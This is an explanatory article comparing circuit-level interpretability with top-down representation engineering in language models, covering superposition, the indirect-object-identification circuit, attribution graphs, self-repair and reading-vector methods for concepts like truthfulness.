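# Population-level activation analysis and circuit-level interpretability of language models

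## Two units of analysis: components and patterns of activity

Interpretability research studies what happens inside a neural network between its input and its output. Researchers study large language models, the networks behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, in two ways. Some work from the bottom up, looking for circuits, which are sets of connected parts that produce a behaviour by passing signals to one another. Others work from the top down. They start from a concept such as honesty, look for a pattern in the network's overall activity that grows stronger when the concept is present, and then try to change what the model does by changing that pattern. Since 2023, much of this top-down work has been called representation engineering.

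Population-level and circuit-level researchers study the same numbers but disagree about which grouping of them can explain a behaviour. Neuroscientists had this disagreement about the brain before anyone had it about language models.

### What a language model computes

A language model works on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. To produce a whole answer, software repeatedly picks a likely token, adds it to the sequence and runs the model again.

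Nearly all current language models are transformers, a network design from 2017. A transformer looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, then passes these vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI model often used in circuit research, has 12 layers and vectors of 768 numbers, and current models are far larger.

Each layer contains attention heads and an MLP (multilayer perceptron). Attention heads carry information from one token position to another. A head computes a weight for each earlier position and adds up information from those positions in proportion to the weights. In "The Eiffel Tower is in", a head working at the word "in" can bring over information from the word "Tower". The MLP works on one position at a time. It multiplies that position's vector by a matrix, applies a simple non-linear function to each of the resulting numbers, and multiplies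 by a second matrix. Strictly, the MLP's neurons are the numbers between the two multiplications, though researchers often use "neuron" for any coordinate of a vector inside the model.

Heads and MLPs do not replace the vector at a position. They add to it. If x is the vector on entering a layer, then, leaving aside a rescaling step, the attention heads turn it into

x′ = x + (the sum of the heads' outputs),

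and the MLP turns that into x′ + MLP(x′). This running total is the residual stream. The Bau Lab, an interpretability group at Northeastern University, credits the idea to a post from the AI company Anthropic. Because everything in the stream arrives by addition, the final vector is the original token vector plus the output of every head and every MLP along the way. A researcher can therefore take the sum apart and ask what each component contributed, or can study the total and ignore where it came from. The architecture allows both.

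An activation is the vector that the model computes at one layer and one token position. A vector of 768 numbers is a point in a space of 768 dimensions, and a direction is a vector in that space. To measure how far an activation points along a direction, researchers start with the dot product, which is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. For the activation (3,1) and the direction (1,1), it is 3×1 + 1×1 = 4. The dot product also equals the product of the two vectors' lengths and the cosine of the angle between them, so it is zero when they are at right angles. Dividing it by the direction's length gives the projection, which is how far the activation extends along that direction. In this example, the projection is 4/√2, or about 2.83. Researchers doing top-down work use the projection as a measure of a concept's strength.

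The model uses dot products to compute the probabilities of the next token. In the notation of *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026), the probability of the next token y after the text x is proportional to exp(λ(x)·γ(y)), where λ(x) is the final activation and γ(y) is a vector that belongs to the token y. The ratio of the probability of "Paris" to that of "Rome" is therefore exp(λ(x)·(γ(Paris) − γ(Rome))). Moving the final activation in the direction γ(Paris) − γ(Rome) raises this ratio by a factor that can be calculated exactly. No such formula holds for earlier activations, because they still have to pass through non-linear layers.

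### Concepts as directions

It would be convenient if every neuron stood for one concept, as Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, remark. An invented example with two neurons shows how a concept can be plainly present without any neuron standing for it. Suppose a model reads four statements and its two neurons take these values:

| Statement | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Dot product with (1,1) | Dot product with (1,−1) |
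|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, about geography | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| True, about arithmetic | 1 | 3 | 4 | −2 |
| False, about geography | 2 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| False, about arithmetic | 0 | 2 | 2 | −2 |

Neuron 1 alone cannot separate the true statements from the false ones. Its values are 0 and 2 for the false statements and 1 and 3 for the true ones, so any cut-off puts at least one statement on the wrong side. Neuron 2 has the same problem. The dot product of the two neurons' values with (1,1) is 4 for both true statements and 2 for both false ones, so a cut-off at 3 separates them. Another direction, (1,−1), represents the topic, so each neuron's value depends on both truth and topic.

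Real neurons mix concepts too, often less tidily. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes a neuron that may respond to city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names, depending on the context. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. The (1,1) direction also has a real counterpart. A survey, *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), reports that Marks and Tegmark found a "truth direction" in language models, along which a linear probe (a small classifier trained on activations) separated true statements from false ones across several topics.

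According to the linear representation hypothesis, neural networks represent features of their input as directions in activation space. A feature can be any property of a text, such as being a question or being about dogs. The idea goes back to word vectors. In 2013, researchers found that the vector for "king" minus the vector for "queen" roughly equals "man" minus "woman", which suggests that many words share one direction for gender. But the finding was less general than it first seemed. Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) point out in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* that GloVe, a well-known set of word vectors, solved 75% of the analogies on one test and under 30% on a larger one.

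People state the linear representation hypothesis in strong and weak versions. The strong version holds that all features a network uses are directions, which is false because some language models place the days of the week on a circle. The weak version holds that only some features are directions, which is nearly impossible to refute because finding a feature that isn't a direction doesn't contradict it. Lee and colleagues would replace both with a narrower claim about one feature, in one model, at one place in the network, on one set of inputs. The exact choice of feature matters. In a small model trained on records of the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for whether the piece belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent reached 99%. The model represented the board linearly, but not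 in the terms that the experimenters had first chosen. *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) likewise treats the hypothesis as a family of hypotheses that differ in which representations they count as the same.

Representation engineering rests on this hypothesis, as the survey *Representation Engineering for Large-Language Models* (2025) acknowledges, but it does not need the strong version. Someone who wants to control honesty in a given model needs a usable direction for honesty in that model, at the layer where they make the change, whether or not the model represents weekdays on a circle.

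*On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models* (2024) proves that, in a simplified mathematical model of language, learning to predict the next token leads to linear representations of the underlying concepts. But Lee and colleagues note that such proofs cover only the last layer, where the dot-product formula above applies, while experiments tend to find the clearest directions and the strongest steering effects in the middle of the network. There is no settled explanation for this mismatch.

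### More concepts than dimensions

In the four-point example, two concepts share two neurons and their directions are at right angles, which leaves no room for a third direction at right angles to both. A language model has the same problem on a much larger scale, because it has thousands of dimensions but presumably has many more concepts than that to represent. The superposition hypothesis is that models fit in the extra concepts by giving them overlapping directions. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) writes this as m ≫ d, where m is the number of features and d is the number of dimensions.

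*Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) distinguishes superposition from polysemantic neurons and treats it as one possible cause of them. The four-point example has polysemantic neurons but no superposition, because its two concepts fit into two dimensions without overlapping.

A third concept, "the statement is in French", might lie along the direction (1,0). A false geography statement sits at (2,0). If being in French adds (2,0), the activation becomes (4,0), and its dot product with (1,1) rises from 2 to 4, the same value as for a true statement. Anyone using the (1,1) direction to detect truth would classify this false French statement as true. This kind of error is called interference.

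Interference does limited damage when concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are active on any one input, because most possible collisions then never happen. For the same reason, *From Approximation to Emergence* names rare features as the natural candidates for superposition, and adds that frequent or safety-critical ones may need cleaner directions. If that is right, it is mildly encouraging for attempts to find a direction for honesty, but the argument is theoretical and does not establish that models give honesty a clean direction.

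Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store Under the Linear Representation Hypothesis?*, worked out how much room there is. They write an activation as a sum,

f = z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ,

where zᵢ is the strength of feature i and aᵢ is the direction along which the model stores it. To read feature i, one takes the dot product of f with a probe vector bᵢ. If bᵢ·aᵢ = 1, the reading comes out as zᵢ plus an error, and the error is the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over all the other features j. Suppose at most k features are active at once, each with a strength of at most 1. Then it is enough to keep every overlap bᵢ·aⱼ below ε/k, and the total error stays below ε. Random directions in a space of many dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so a great many of them can meet this condition. The number of dimensions required grows at most like k² log m. Read the other way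 round, for a fixed k the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of dimensions.

They also proved that linear probes need more dimensions than non-linear decoders to recover the same features. A non-linear decoder could recover them from on the order of k log(m/k) dimensions. Linear probes need a number close to quadratic in k, so ten times as many simultaneously active features require roughly a hundred times as many dimensions. A network can therefore store its features linearly but in too few dimensions for linear probes to read them.

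Garg and colleagues also point out that the direction along which a model stores a concept can differ from the best direction for detecting it, which matters for both reading and steering. Suppose a model stores "cat" along (1,0) and "happy" along (1,1). Reading "cat" with (1,0) also picks up "happy", since (1,0)·(1,1) = 1. Reading it with (1,−1) gives 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". So (1,−1) is the better probe, but steering along it would not move the activation purely in the "cat" direction.

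The evidence that real language models work this way is good for the broad claim and weaker for the details. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues studied small artificial networks. They expected superposition to generalise to real networks, but were much less sure about the geometric arrangements they had seen. Since then, according to *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers have found many directions that are considerably cleaner than single neurons, some of which affect behaviour when changed.

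That last condition matters because a probe along (1,1) would separate the four statements perfectly even if no later layer used the sum of the two neurons. Lee and colleagues distinguish between the formation of a representation, which a probe can establish, and the model's use of it, which requires an intervention to establish. Much of the literature has conflated the two.

### Two views of the brain

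The contrast between circuits and patterns of activity came to language models from neuroscience. In 2021 David Barack, of the University of Pennsylvania, and John Krakauer, of Johns Hopkins University, described two views of how the brain produces cognition. They named one after Charles Sherrington, who explained reflexes by the connections between nerve cells, and the other after John Hopfield, who showed how a distributed network can compute. (The Hopfieldian view is not a claim about Hopfield networks, the memory model that also bears his name.)

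On the Sherringtonian view, specific neurons produce cognition by transforming signals and passing them to other specific neurons. Barack and Krakauer illustrate this with an experiment in which a monkey watches a cloud of moving dots and moves its eyes to show which way most of them are going. A Sherringtonian explanation traces the monkey's choice from cell to cell. Cells in one visual area respond to the motion and signal cells in a second area. Activity in this second area climbs as the evidence adds up, and the monkey makes its choice when the activity crosses a threshold.

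The Hopfieldian view treats the activity of a whole population of neurons as a point in a space, and thinking as movement through that space or the transformation of one space into another. In the dots experiment, many cells in the second area do not accumulate evidence individually; the pattern appears only when researchers combine their activity. In a similar task, researchers recorded from another region, the prefrontal cortex, and plotted the population's activity with one axis for the strength of the motion and another for the monkey's choice. The activity traced a path through that space as the monkey decided. On this view, the path explains the decision, and the wiring explains, at a lower level, how the path comes about. Barack and Krakauer compare this to a ball breaking a window. The ball's speed and hardness explain the break, while its molecular structure explains its hardness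 and so belongs one level down.

A population code in the motor cortex gives a simple example of such a space. In *Spaces in the Brain*, Balkenius and Gärdenfors (2016) describe cells there that each respond most before arm movements in one preferred direction. The sum of these directions, each weighted by how strongly its cell responds, points where the arm is about to go. Balkenius and Gärdenfors measure the similarity of two activity patterns by the cosine of the angle between them, which is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths.

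Barack and Krakauer favor the Hopfieldian view. One of their better cases is a memory task in which the population activity of monkeys varied in fewer independent ways on trials where the animals made mistakes. That number is a property of the population, not of any single cell. The two sides disagree about whether the connections between neurons belong in the explanation at all. Barack and Krakauer note that the dispute is not about single neurons versus groups, since a Sherringtonian can accept that groups matter, provided that the explanation rests on the connections between their members. They also admit that, although they can plot the paths that population activity takes, they still need a theory of what computation a path performs.

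### From brains to language models

In *Representation Engineering*, Zou, Phan and colleagues (2023) applied this contrast to language models and gave the top-down approach its name. Others had already trained probes on activations and added vectors to them, but Zou, Phan and colleagues contributed a common framework for reading and changing concepts, with representations as the basic unit.

Zou and colleagues compared bottom-up and top-down research using the vision scientist David Marr's levels of analysis, which distinguish the problem a system solves, the algorithm that solves it, and the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. For bottom-up research, they placed node-to-node connections at the level of the algorithm, with neurons, pathways and circuits as the parts. For top-down research, they placed representational spaces at the level of the algorithm, with the global activity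 of populations of neurons as the implementation.

Advocates of the top-down approach argue partly from complex systems in general. They cite the physicist P. W. Anderson, who argued in his essay "More Is Different" that knowing the parts is not enough to explain complex phenomena. One could in principle derive psychology from neurotransmitters, or understand a program from its assembly code, but trying is seldom useful. In the talk *Improving AI Safety with Top-Down Interpretability*, Zou (2024) used the example of the ideal gas law, which predicts a gas's behavior from pressure, volume and temperature without tracking its molecules. The analogy describes a goal more than it provides evidence. Statistical mechanics explains why three quantities are enough for a gas. Zou had no comparable theory to explain why an honesty score should be enough for a language model, so experiments have to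 establish whether it is.

Zou and colleagues also argue that the robustness of neural networks is incompatible with a purely circuit-based account. Researchers can remove whole layers from ResNets, image networks that also add each layer's output to a running total, and the networks still work surprisingly well. Language models show similar robustness. The conclusion seems too strong, because a circuit with backup parts would survive the same damage, but the evidence does count against any explanation in which one fixed chain of components is indispensable. Zou and colleagues concede that the field needs both kinds of research, with "staircases" between the bottom level and the top.

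The comparison with the brain is imperfect in a way that favours the bottom-up approach. A neuroscientist records from a small sample of cells and rarely knows the full wiring, so it helps that a path through a population's activity space looks much the same whichever cells are sampled. A researcher with access to a language model's weights can read every activation and connection, and can rerun the same input as often as needed. Bottom-up researchers can also use directions instead of neurons as their nodes, including directions that sparse autoencoders (networks trained to rebuild activations from a few active parts) find without labels. Directions can therefore appear in both kinds of explanation, which differ in the role they give to connections.

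For the four statements, a bottom-up explanation of why the model calls one true would name the heads and MLPs whose outputs push the activation along (1,1), the earlier signals they depend on, and the later components that turn the result into the word "true". Researchers would test it by activation patching, which means replacing one internal value with the value from another run to see whether the answer changes. A top-down explanation would be that the activation lies far enough along (1,1), whichever components put it there. Researchers would test this by adding (1,1) to the activation of the false geography statement, which moves it from (2,0) to (3,1), the position of the true one. If the model then calls the statement true, the experiment supports the claim that position along this direction controls the answer, but it does not show which later components respond to that position.

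## How circuit analysis explains a behaviour

Bottom-up researchers start with a specific behaviour and work back from the model's output to the components responsible. In the standard example, Wang, Variengien and colleagues traced how GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" (*Interpretability in the Wild*, 2022). The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object, so researchers call the task indirect object identification. Researchers still use the task. According to *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026), part of its appeal is that the answer is a single token, which makes success easy to score.

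### Working back from the answer

A researcher first needs a number that measures the behaviour. Wang and colleagues used the logit difference. A logit is the score a model gives a token before converting scores into probabilities, and the difference between two tokens' logits is the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. Over sentences built from 15 templates, the right name's logit exceeded the wrong name's by 3.56 on average. A gap of that size makes the right name about 35 times as probable as the wrong one.

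The researcher also needs a second input that lacks the information under study but is otherwise similar. Wang and colleagues replaced the names with three unrelated ones, as in "When Anna and Tom went to the store, Lucy gave a drink to". No name appears twice, so the sentence has no single correct answer. The original sentence is the clean input and the altered one is the corrupted input.

In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on the corrupted input and saves its activations, then runs it on the clean input while overwriting one component's output with the saved value. The model computes everything after that component as usual. If the logit difference falls sharply, the component was carrying information that the answer depended on. Researchers also patch activations from the clean run into the corrupted one to see which components restore the answer.

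Patching a whole head doesn't show whether it affects the output directly or through later heads. Wang and colleagues therefore developed path patching, which overwrites a head's output only along chosen connections. They began with the direct path from each head to the logits, and found that three heads in the last few layers supplied most of the push towards "Mary", while two others pushed against it. The three helpful heads, which they called name mover heads, attend mostly to "Mary" and copy whatever name they attend to. When Wang and colleagues simulated each of them attending fully to some other name, that name was among its five highest-scoring tokens over 95% of the time, compared with under 20% for an average head.

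A head's query, a vector computed at its own position, partly determines where it attends. To find out why the name movers attend to "Mary" and not "John", Wang and colleagues therefore patched the paths leading into the name movers' queries. They found four heads that attend to the second "John" and reduce the name movers' attention to the first. They also found earlier heads that detect the repetition. The signal these heads pass on is mainly about the position of the first "John". Swapping in a signal from a sentence where that position differed did at least 88% as much damage as patching the four heads, while changing the repeated name and keeping its position did less than 8% as much.

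The finished circuit has 26 heads in seven classes. It amounts to a short algorithm that finds the repeated name, stops attending to it, and copies the other name.

### Testing the circuit

To test a circuit, researchers disable everything outside it and measure how much of the behaviour remains. Setting a component's output to zero is a crude way to do this, because later components may depend on its usual value. Wang and colleagues used mean ablation, which replaces the output with its average over a reference set. Their reference set was the three-name sentences, so the replacement outputs carried information about grammar but not about which name was repeated.

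Researchers often express the result as faithfulness:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(M) − m(∅)),

where m is the metric, M is the whole model, C is the circuit with everything else ablated, and ∅ is the model with every candidate component ablated. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the logit difference is 4.0 for the whole model, 3.1 for the circuit and 1.0 for the empty circuit. Faithfulness is then 2.1/3.0, or 70%. Simply dividing 3.1 by 4.0 would give 78%, which credits the circuit with performance that the model has without it. The score can also exceed 100%, if the circuit leaves out components that push against the answer.

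Wang and colleagues reported the gap between the model's logit difference, 3.56, and the circuit's, without subtracting a baseline. The gap was 0.46, or 13%, so the circuit reached 87% of the model's logit difference. But they left every MLP running in this test. In a separate test, the model could not do the task once they removed all the MLPs after the first layer, so their account omits something the behaviour needs.

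Faithfulness is weak evidence on its own. Wang and colleagues built a simpler circuit without some of the heads they knew to be involved, and its gap was only 0.1, smaller than the full circuit's. A model might also contain two separate circuits that each do the whole job, in which case either one would look perfectly faithful and neither would be the full explanation. So they added a completeness test. For any set K of heads in the circuit, removing K from the circuit and removing K from the whole model should have similar effects:

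|F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| should be small,

where F is the average logit difference. The circuit passed when they chose K at random or removed one class of heads at a time. When they searched for the worst K, they found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the behaviour itself. The circuit is a good description of GPT-2 small in normal operation and a poor one of what it does under some kinds of damage.

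Researchers should also be able to use a circuit to predict new behaviour. If the model finds "Mary" by ruling out the repeated name, repeating "Mary" as well should cause errors. When Wang and colleagues inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day", the model ranked the wrong name above the right one 23% of the time, compared with 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead. They concede that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

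The circuit is now so well known that an automated agent that appears to rediscover it may be reproducing it from training data. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) includes a GPT-5 answer that describes the name movers and the heads that suppress "John". The answer credits the discovery to Anthropic, although most of the team worked at Redwood Research.

### From heads to features

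Attention heads are large parts that do different jobs on different texts, and single neurons mix concepts. Circuit researchers have therefore looked for better parts. One source is the sparse autoencoder, which rewrites an activation x as a sum,

x ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + … + zₙdₙ,

in which n is large but nearly all the strengths zᵢ are zero on any one input. Training penalises both the error in the sum and the amount of activity in the z's. Each dᵢ is a feature's direction. Since the features come without labels, researchers have to name them afterwards, mostly by reading texts on which each one is active.

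In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) adapted this idea to study connections. They used a transcoder, which reads an MLP's input and predicts its output, so its features can stand in for the MLP's neurons. In their cross-layer version, each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one. Using these predictions in place of all the MLPs gives a replacement model, whose features people can often label.

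To explain one answer, researchers build a version of the replacement model for that prompt alone. They hold the attention patterns at their values from the original run and add back the transcoder's errors as uninterpreted "error nodes". The output matches the original model's exactly, but only because of these corrections. With attention fixed, each feature's effect on a later one is linear. The strength of the connection is the first feature's activation times a weight, and a feature's total input is the sum of its incoming connections. The attribution graph is the network of these connections, running from the prompt's tokens through the features to the predicted token.

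### What attribution graphs have found

In the companion paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model released in October 2024. Given "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model answers "Austin". The graph contains a path from "Dallas" features to "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". It also contains a more direct path from Dallas to Austin. To check the two-step path in the real model, Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features taken from a prompt about Oakland, and the model answered "Sacramento".

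Ameisen and colleagues found that a model adding 36 and 59 uses one path to work out the last digit and others to estimate the size of the sum, then combines the results to get 95. Suppressing the features for the final 6 of 36 left the size estimate mostly intact but changed the answer to 98. Suppressing the features for the final 9 of 59 changed it to 91. If the model were adding the remaining digit to itself, that would explain the 98, since 9 + 9 ends in 8, but the second answer would have been 92. Interventions like these are good evidence that separate paths exist, but weaker evidence of exactly how each one works.

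How much of a model these graphs explain depends on the measure. Without the corrections, the full replacement model for a small 18-layer model chose the same top token as the original on 50% of test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues had limited these to prompts that the original answered correctly with under 80% confidence, to exclude trivial cases. In one example graph, 61% of the influence on the output could be traced back to the prompt's tokens, and the rest began in error nodes. Their standard pruning cuts the number of nodes roughly tenfold and loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. For Claude 3.5 Haiku, Lindsey and colleagues say that the graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even their successes capture only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. The published examples therefore show that particular mechanisms exist, but they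 are not a representative sample of how the model usually works.

The connections also become less reliable across more layers. Ameisen and colleagues disturbed the same features in the original model and in the prompt-specific replacement model. One layer later, the effects in the two models had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over further layers.

The most serious gap is that the graphs don't explain attention. They show what information moved between tokens, but not why the model moved it. Ameisen and colleagues give the example of a text that mentions "Aunt Sally" and later breaks off after "Aunt". The graph shows that the model predicts "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but omits the key step of finding the word that followed "Aunt" last time. The indirect-object circuit consists largely of steps like this. The central finding about that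 circuit is why the name movers attend to "Mary", and a method that takes attention patterns as given would explain little of this.

Outside researchers can check some of this with the library announced in Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025), which generates attribution graphs for popular models whose weights are public.

### Features are directions too

Each of these features is itself a set of directions. A cross-layer transcoder feature reads the residual stream along one direction and writes to later layers along others. This fits Garg and colleagues' point that the best direction for detecting a concept may differ from the one along which a model stores it. Swapping "Texas" for "California" is also much the same operation as steering, since it weakens the activation along some directions and strengthens it along others.

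The attribution graph also shows how the features are connected: "Dallas" helped to activate "Texas", which then promoted "Austin". A researcher who found a "Texas" direction from contrast pairs could change the answer in the same way without knowing about either connection. The two methods can be combined, and researchers have traced circuits in models while steering them. Researchers disagree on the separate question of whether sparse autoencoder features are better than simpler directions for detecting or controlling a concept.

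### Training models to have small circuits

Transcoders give a simpler description of a model that is already trained, but parts of that description may reflect the transcoder rather than the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI avoided this problem by training models to be simpler from the start. They trained small transformers on Python code and, after each training step, set all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 was nonzero. Each neuron in a sparse model has only a few input and output connections, so the model has less opportunity to spread one concept over many neurons.

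The researchers then wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a string with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. For each task, an automatic procedure searched for the smallest circuit that could reach a set level of performance with every other part of the model fixed at its average value. The circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. Removing only the circuit severely harmed performance, which is evidence that the model does not have a second full copy of it.

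The circuit for closing strings has 12 nodes and 9 connections. At the opening mark, an early MLP computes one value for whether the token is a quotation mark and another for whether it is single or double. A later attention head uses the first value to find the mark and copies the second to the end of the string, where that value determines the closing mark. This account is far more complete than any of the indirect-object circuit because it goes down to individual weights.

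Gao and colleagues also used a circuit to predict a failure. One of their models estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the preceding tokens. If that is right, adding tokens should dilute the average and cause the model to close long nested lists incorrectly. The model made this error, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Because the prediction came from the mechanism and held outside the small model, it is better evidence for the value of circuits than the repeated "Mary" example.

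*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) extends the result to single weights. A substantial fraction of the nonzero weights in these models can be interpreted individually, unlike in the ordinary model used for comparison.

Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models are extremely inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They had trouble keeping the circuits interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. They also trained sparse models alongside existing ordinary ones, with learned maps between the two sets of activations, so that the sparse model could be used to explain the ordinary one. They describe those results as preliminary.

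### The case against circuits

Zou and colleagues objected to circuit analysis in 2023 on two grounds. Finding a circuit takes considerable manual effort, and the layer-removal argument described earlier made them doubt that circuits could fully explain a neural network even in principle. The dispute continues. *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction* (2026) cites "The misguided quest for mechanistic AI interpretability", a 2025 commentary by Dan Hendrycks (one of Zou's co-authors) and Laura Hiscott.

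The practical objection still mostly holds, because people do most of the interpreting even though software now does much of the searching. Gao and colleagues chose three circuits that looked simple, in models designed to be easy to interpret, and still spent about a researcher-day on each. Ameisen and colleagues group related features by hand and say that their graphs still take considerable time to understand.

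The objection from layer removal is harder to assess because it depends on why the networks still work after the removal. Zou and colleagues cited *The Hydra Effect*, in which McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a model with 7 billion parameters as it recalled facts. McGrath and colleagues measured each layer's importance both by how much its output directly added to the logit of the most likely token and by how much that logit fell when they ablated the layer. For most layers and prompts, the second figure was smaller than the first, although it should have been at least as large because ablating a layer also disrupts the layers that depend on it.

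Later layers compensated for the ablation. In one example, ablating the attention heads in layer 18 made those in layer 20 contribute more. Some late MLPs, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, also lowered it less. The other attention layers hardly changed. For ablations around the middle of the network, these compensating responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. The responses came from particular places that a circuit diagram could include, whereas we would expect a more spread-out response if the computation were spread evenly through the network.

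Wang and colleagues had already seen this effect on a smaller scale. When they knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads began to copy the name. They added eight of these backup heads to the circuit. They guessed that the cause was dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network and so encourages redundancy. Dropout can't be the whole explanation, because McGrath and colleagues saw the effect in a model trained without it.

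Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for the mechanisms of self-repair by removing individual heads on ordinary text. They found that part of the effect comes from the step that rescales the residual stream before the model computes its output. Removing a head usually shortens the stream's vector, so the rescaling enlarges everything that remains, including other components' support for the right token. This doesn't require any component to detect the removal, and on average it offset very roughly 30% of a head's direct effect.

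They traced another part to neurons that counteract earlier heads. Suppose a head adds 1.0 to the right token's logit and a later neuron responds by subtracting 0.7. The logit falls by only 0.3 when the head is removed because the subtraction stops too, though it looks as if another component has taken over the head's job.

Rushing and Nanda describe what causes the backup name movers to take over from the name movers. The backup heads start copying names, even with the name movers intact, if they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Both groups seem to respond to the same signal that a name needs copying. Normally the signal disappears after the name movers act, but if they are missing, it persists and the backup heads respond to it.

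In these cases, circuit analysis partly explains why the model still works after the damage. Rushing and Nanda found that the amount of repair varied greatly from token to token and sometimes exceeded the original loss. Different neurons were involved on different tokens, and for one head, no neuron ranked among the ten most important for repair on more than 16% of the tokens. Some of the repair may also be an artefact of ablation, which puts a model into states that no real input would produce.

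Rushing and Nanda's tentative explanation also partly supports Zou and colleagues. They suggest that many components each slightly refine a draft of the answer in the residual stream, so that several heads can do the same job and whichever comes first does it. Zou and colleagues cited similar gradual refinement in image networks as evidence for their view. But Rushing and Nanda also report that heads that do basic jobs, such as copying information from the previous token, do not seem to have replacements, which counts against their explanation. If they are right about the other heads, a circuit found on one set of prompts shows which components did the work on those prompts, though other components could have done it.

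## Reading a concept from activations

To find a direction for honesty, a top-down researcher designs inputs that differ in honesty, collects the model's activations on them, and turns those activations into one vector. Zou and colleagues called their version of this procedure Linear Artificial Tomography (LAT), by analogy with brain imaging. LAT fits a linear model in the last step.

### Designing the inputs

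LAT has separate templates for concepts and functions. Concepts are properties the model can evaluate in a text, such as truthfulness or risk, while functions are things the model does, such as lying.

The researcher places each example text in a template that asks about the concept. The truthfulness template begins "Consider the amount of truthfulness in the following answer", gives a question and an answer, and breaks off after "The amount of truthfulness in the answer is". To predict the next word well, the model has to judge how truthful the answer is. When Zou and colleagues fed in scenarios without asking how happy each one was, the resulting direction was much worse at picking the happier of two scenarios.

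To find a direction for a function, the researcher needs one version of the input in which the model performs the function and another in which it doesn't. For honesty, Zou and colleagues used each true statement twice, once after an instruction to pretend to be an honest person and once after an instruction to pretend to be a dishonest one. These are contrast pairs because only the instruction differs. However, a direction found this way might track the instruction to play a dishonest character instead of the act of lying.

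### Collecting the activations

The researcher runs the model on each input and saves activations from a chosen layer and token position. Let h(x) be the activation at the last token of the text x, T(s) the template T filled in with the example s, and S the set of examples. For a concept c, the researcher collects one activation per example:

A_c = { h(T_c(s)) : s in S }.

For a function f, each example is an instruction q with a response a, and the researcher collects an activation at every token of the response, because the model has to perform the function throughout. Writing a₁…aₖ for the response cut off after k tokens, the two sets are

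A_f⁺ = { h(T_f⁺(q, a₁…aₖ)) : (q, a) in S, k = 1, …, length of a },

A_f⁻ = { h(T_f⁻(q, a₁…aₖ)) : (q, a) in S, k = 1, …, length of a },

where T_f⁺ contains the instruction to perform the function and T_f⁻ the contrasting instruction.

The last token is the default position for reading a concept because the model's judgement comes next, but other positions can be better. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 chat model, directions read at the last token picked the happier scenario 79.2% of the time. When the prompt also included a random suggested answer, accuracy fell to 67.8%. For directions read at the word "happiness" in the template, accuracy was 76.5% without the suggestion and 74.6% with it.

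### Fitting a direction

If the examples have labels, the simplest rule is to use the mean-difference vector. In the four-statement example from the first section, the true statements are at (3,1) and (1,3), averaging (2,2). The false ones are at (2,0) and (0,2), averaging (1,1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives (1,1), the truth direction.

Zou and colleagues mostly used principal component analysis (PCA) on the differences between paired activations. Given differences d₁, …, dₙ with mean d̄, PCA finds the unit vector v that maximises

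Σᵢ (v·(dᵢ − d̄))²,

so v is the direction along which the differences vary most. This v is the reading vector, and the score of a new text x is the dot product

score(x) = h(x)·v.

Pairing the two geography statements gives (3,1) − (2,0) = (1,1), and pairing the two arithmetic statements gives (1,3) − (0,2) = (1,1). PCA subtracts the mean first, and because the two differences are the same, this would leave only zeros. For functions, Zou and colleagues therefore reverse the sign of every other difference. That gives (1,1) and (−1,−1), which have a mean of zero and vary only along (1,1), so PCA and the mean difference give the same direction.

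PCA and the mean difference can disagree if the pairs are badly matched. Suppose we pair each true statement with the false statement on the other topic. The differences are then (3,−1) and (−1,3). If we include each in both orders, so that the mean is zero, the sum that PCA maximises is 8 along (1,1) and 32 along (1,−1). PCA would therefore return (1,−1), the topic direction. The mean difference would still be (1,1), because each topic appears equally often among the true and false statements.

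Zou and colleagues often paired examples at random and found that this usually worked, typically with 5 to 128 pairs. They warn that a small sample sometimes happens to vary in a superficial feature. When the first component captures that feature, the run does much worse than average.

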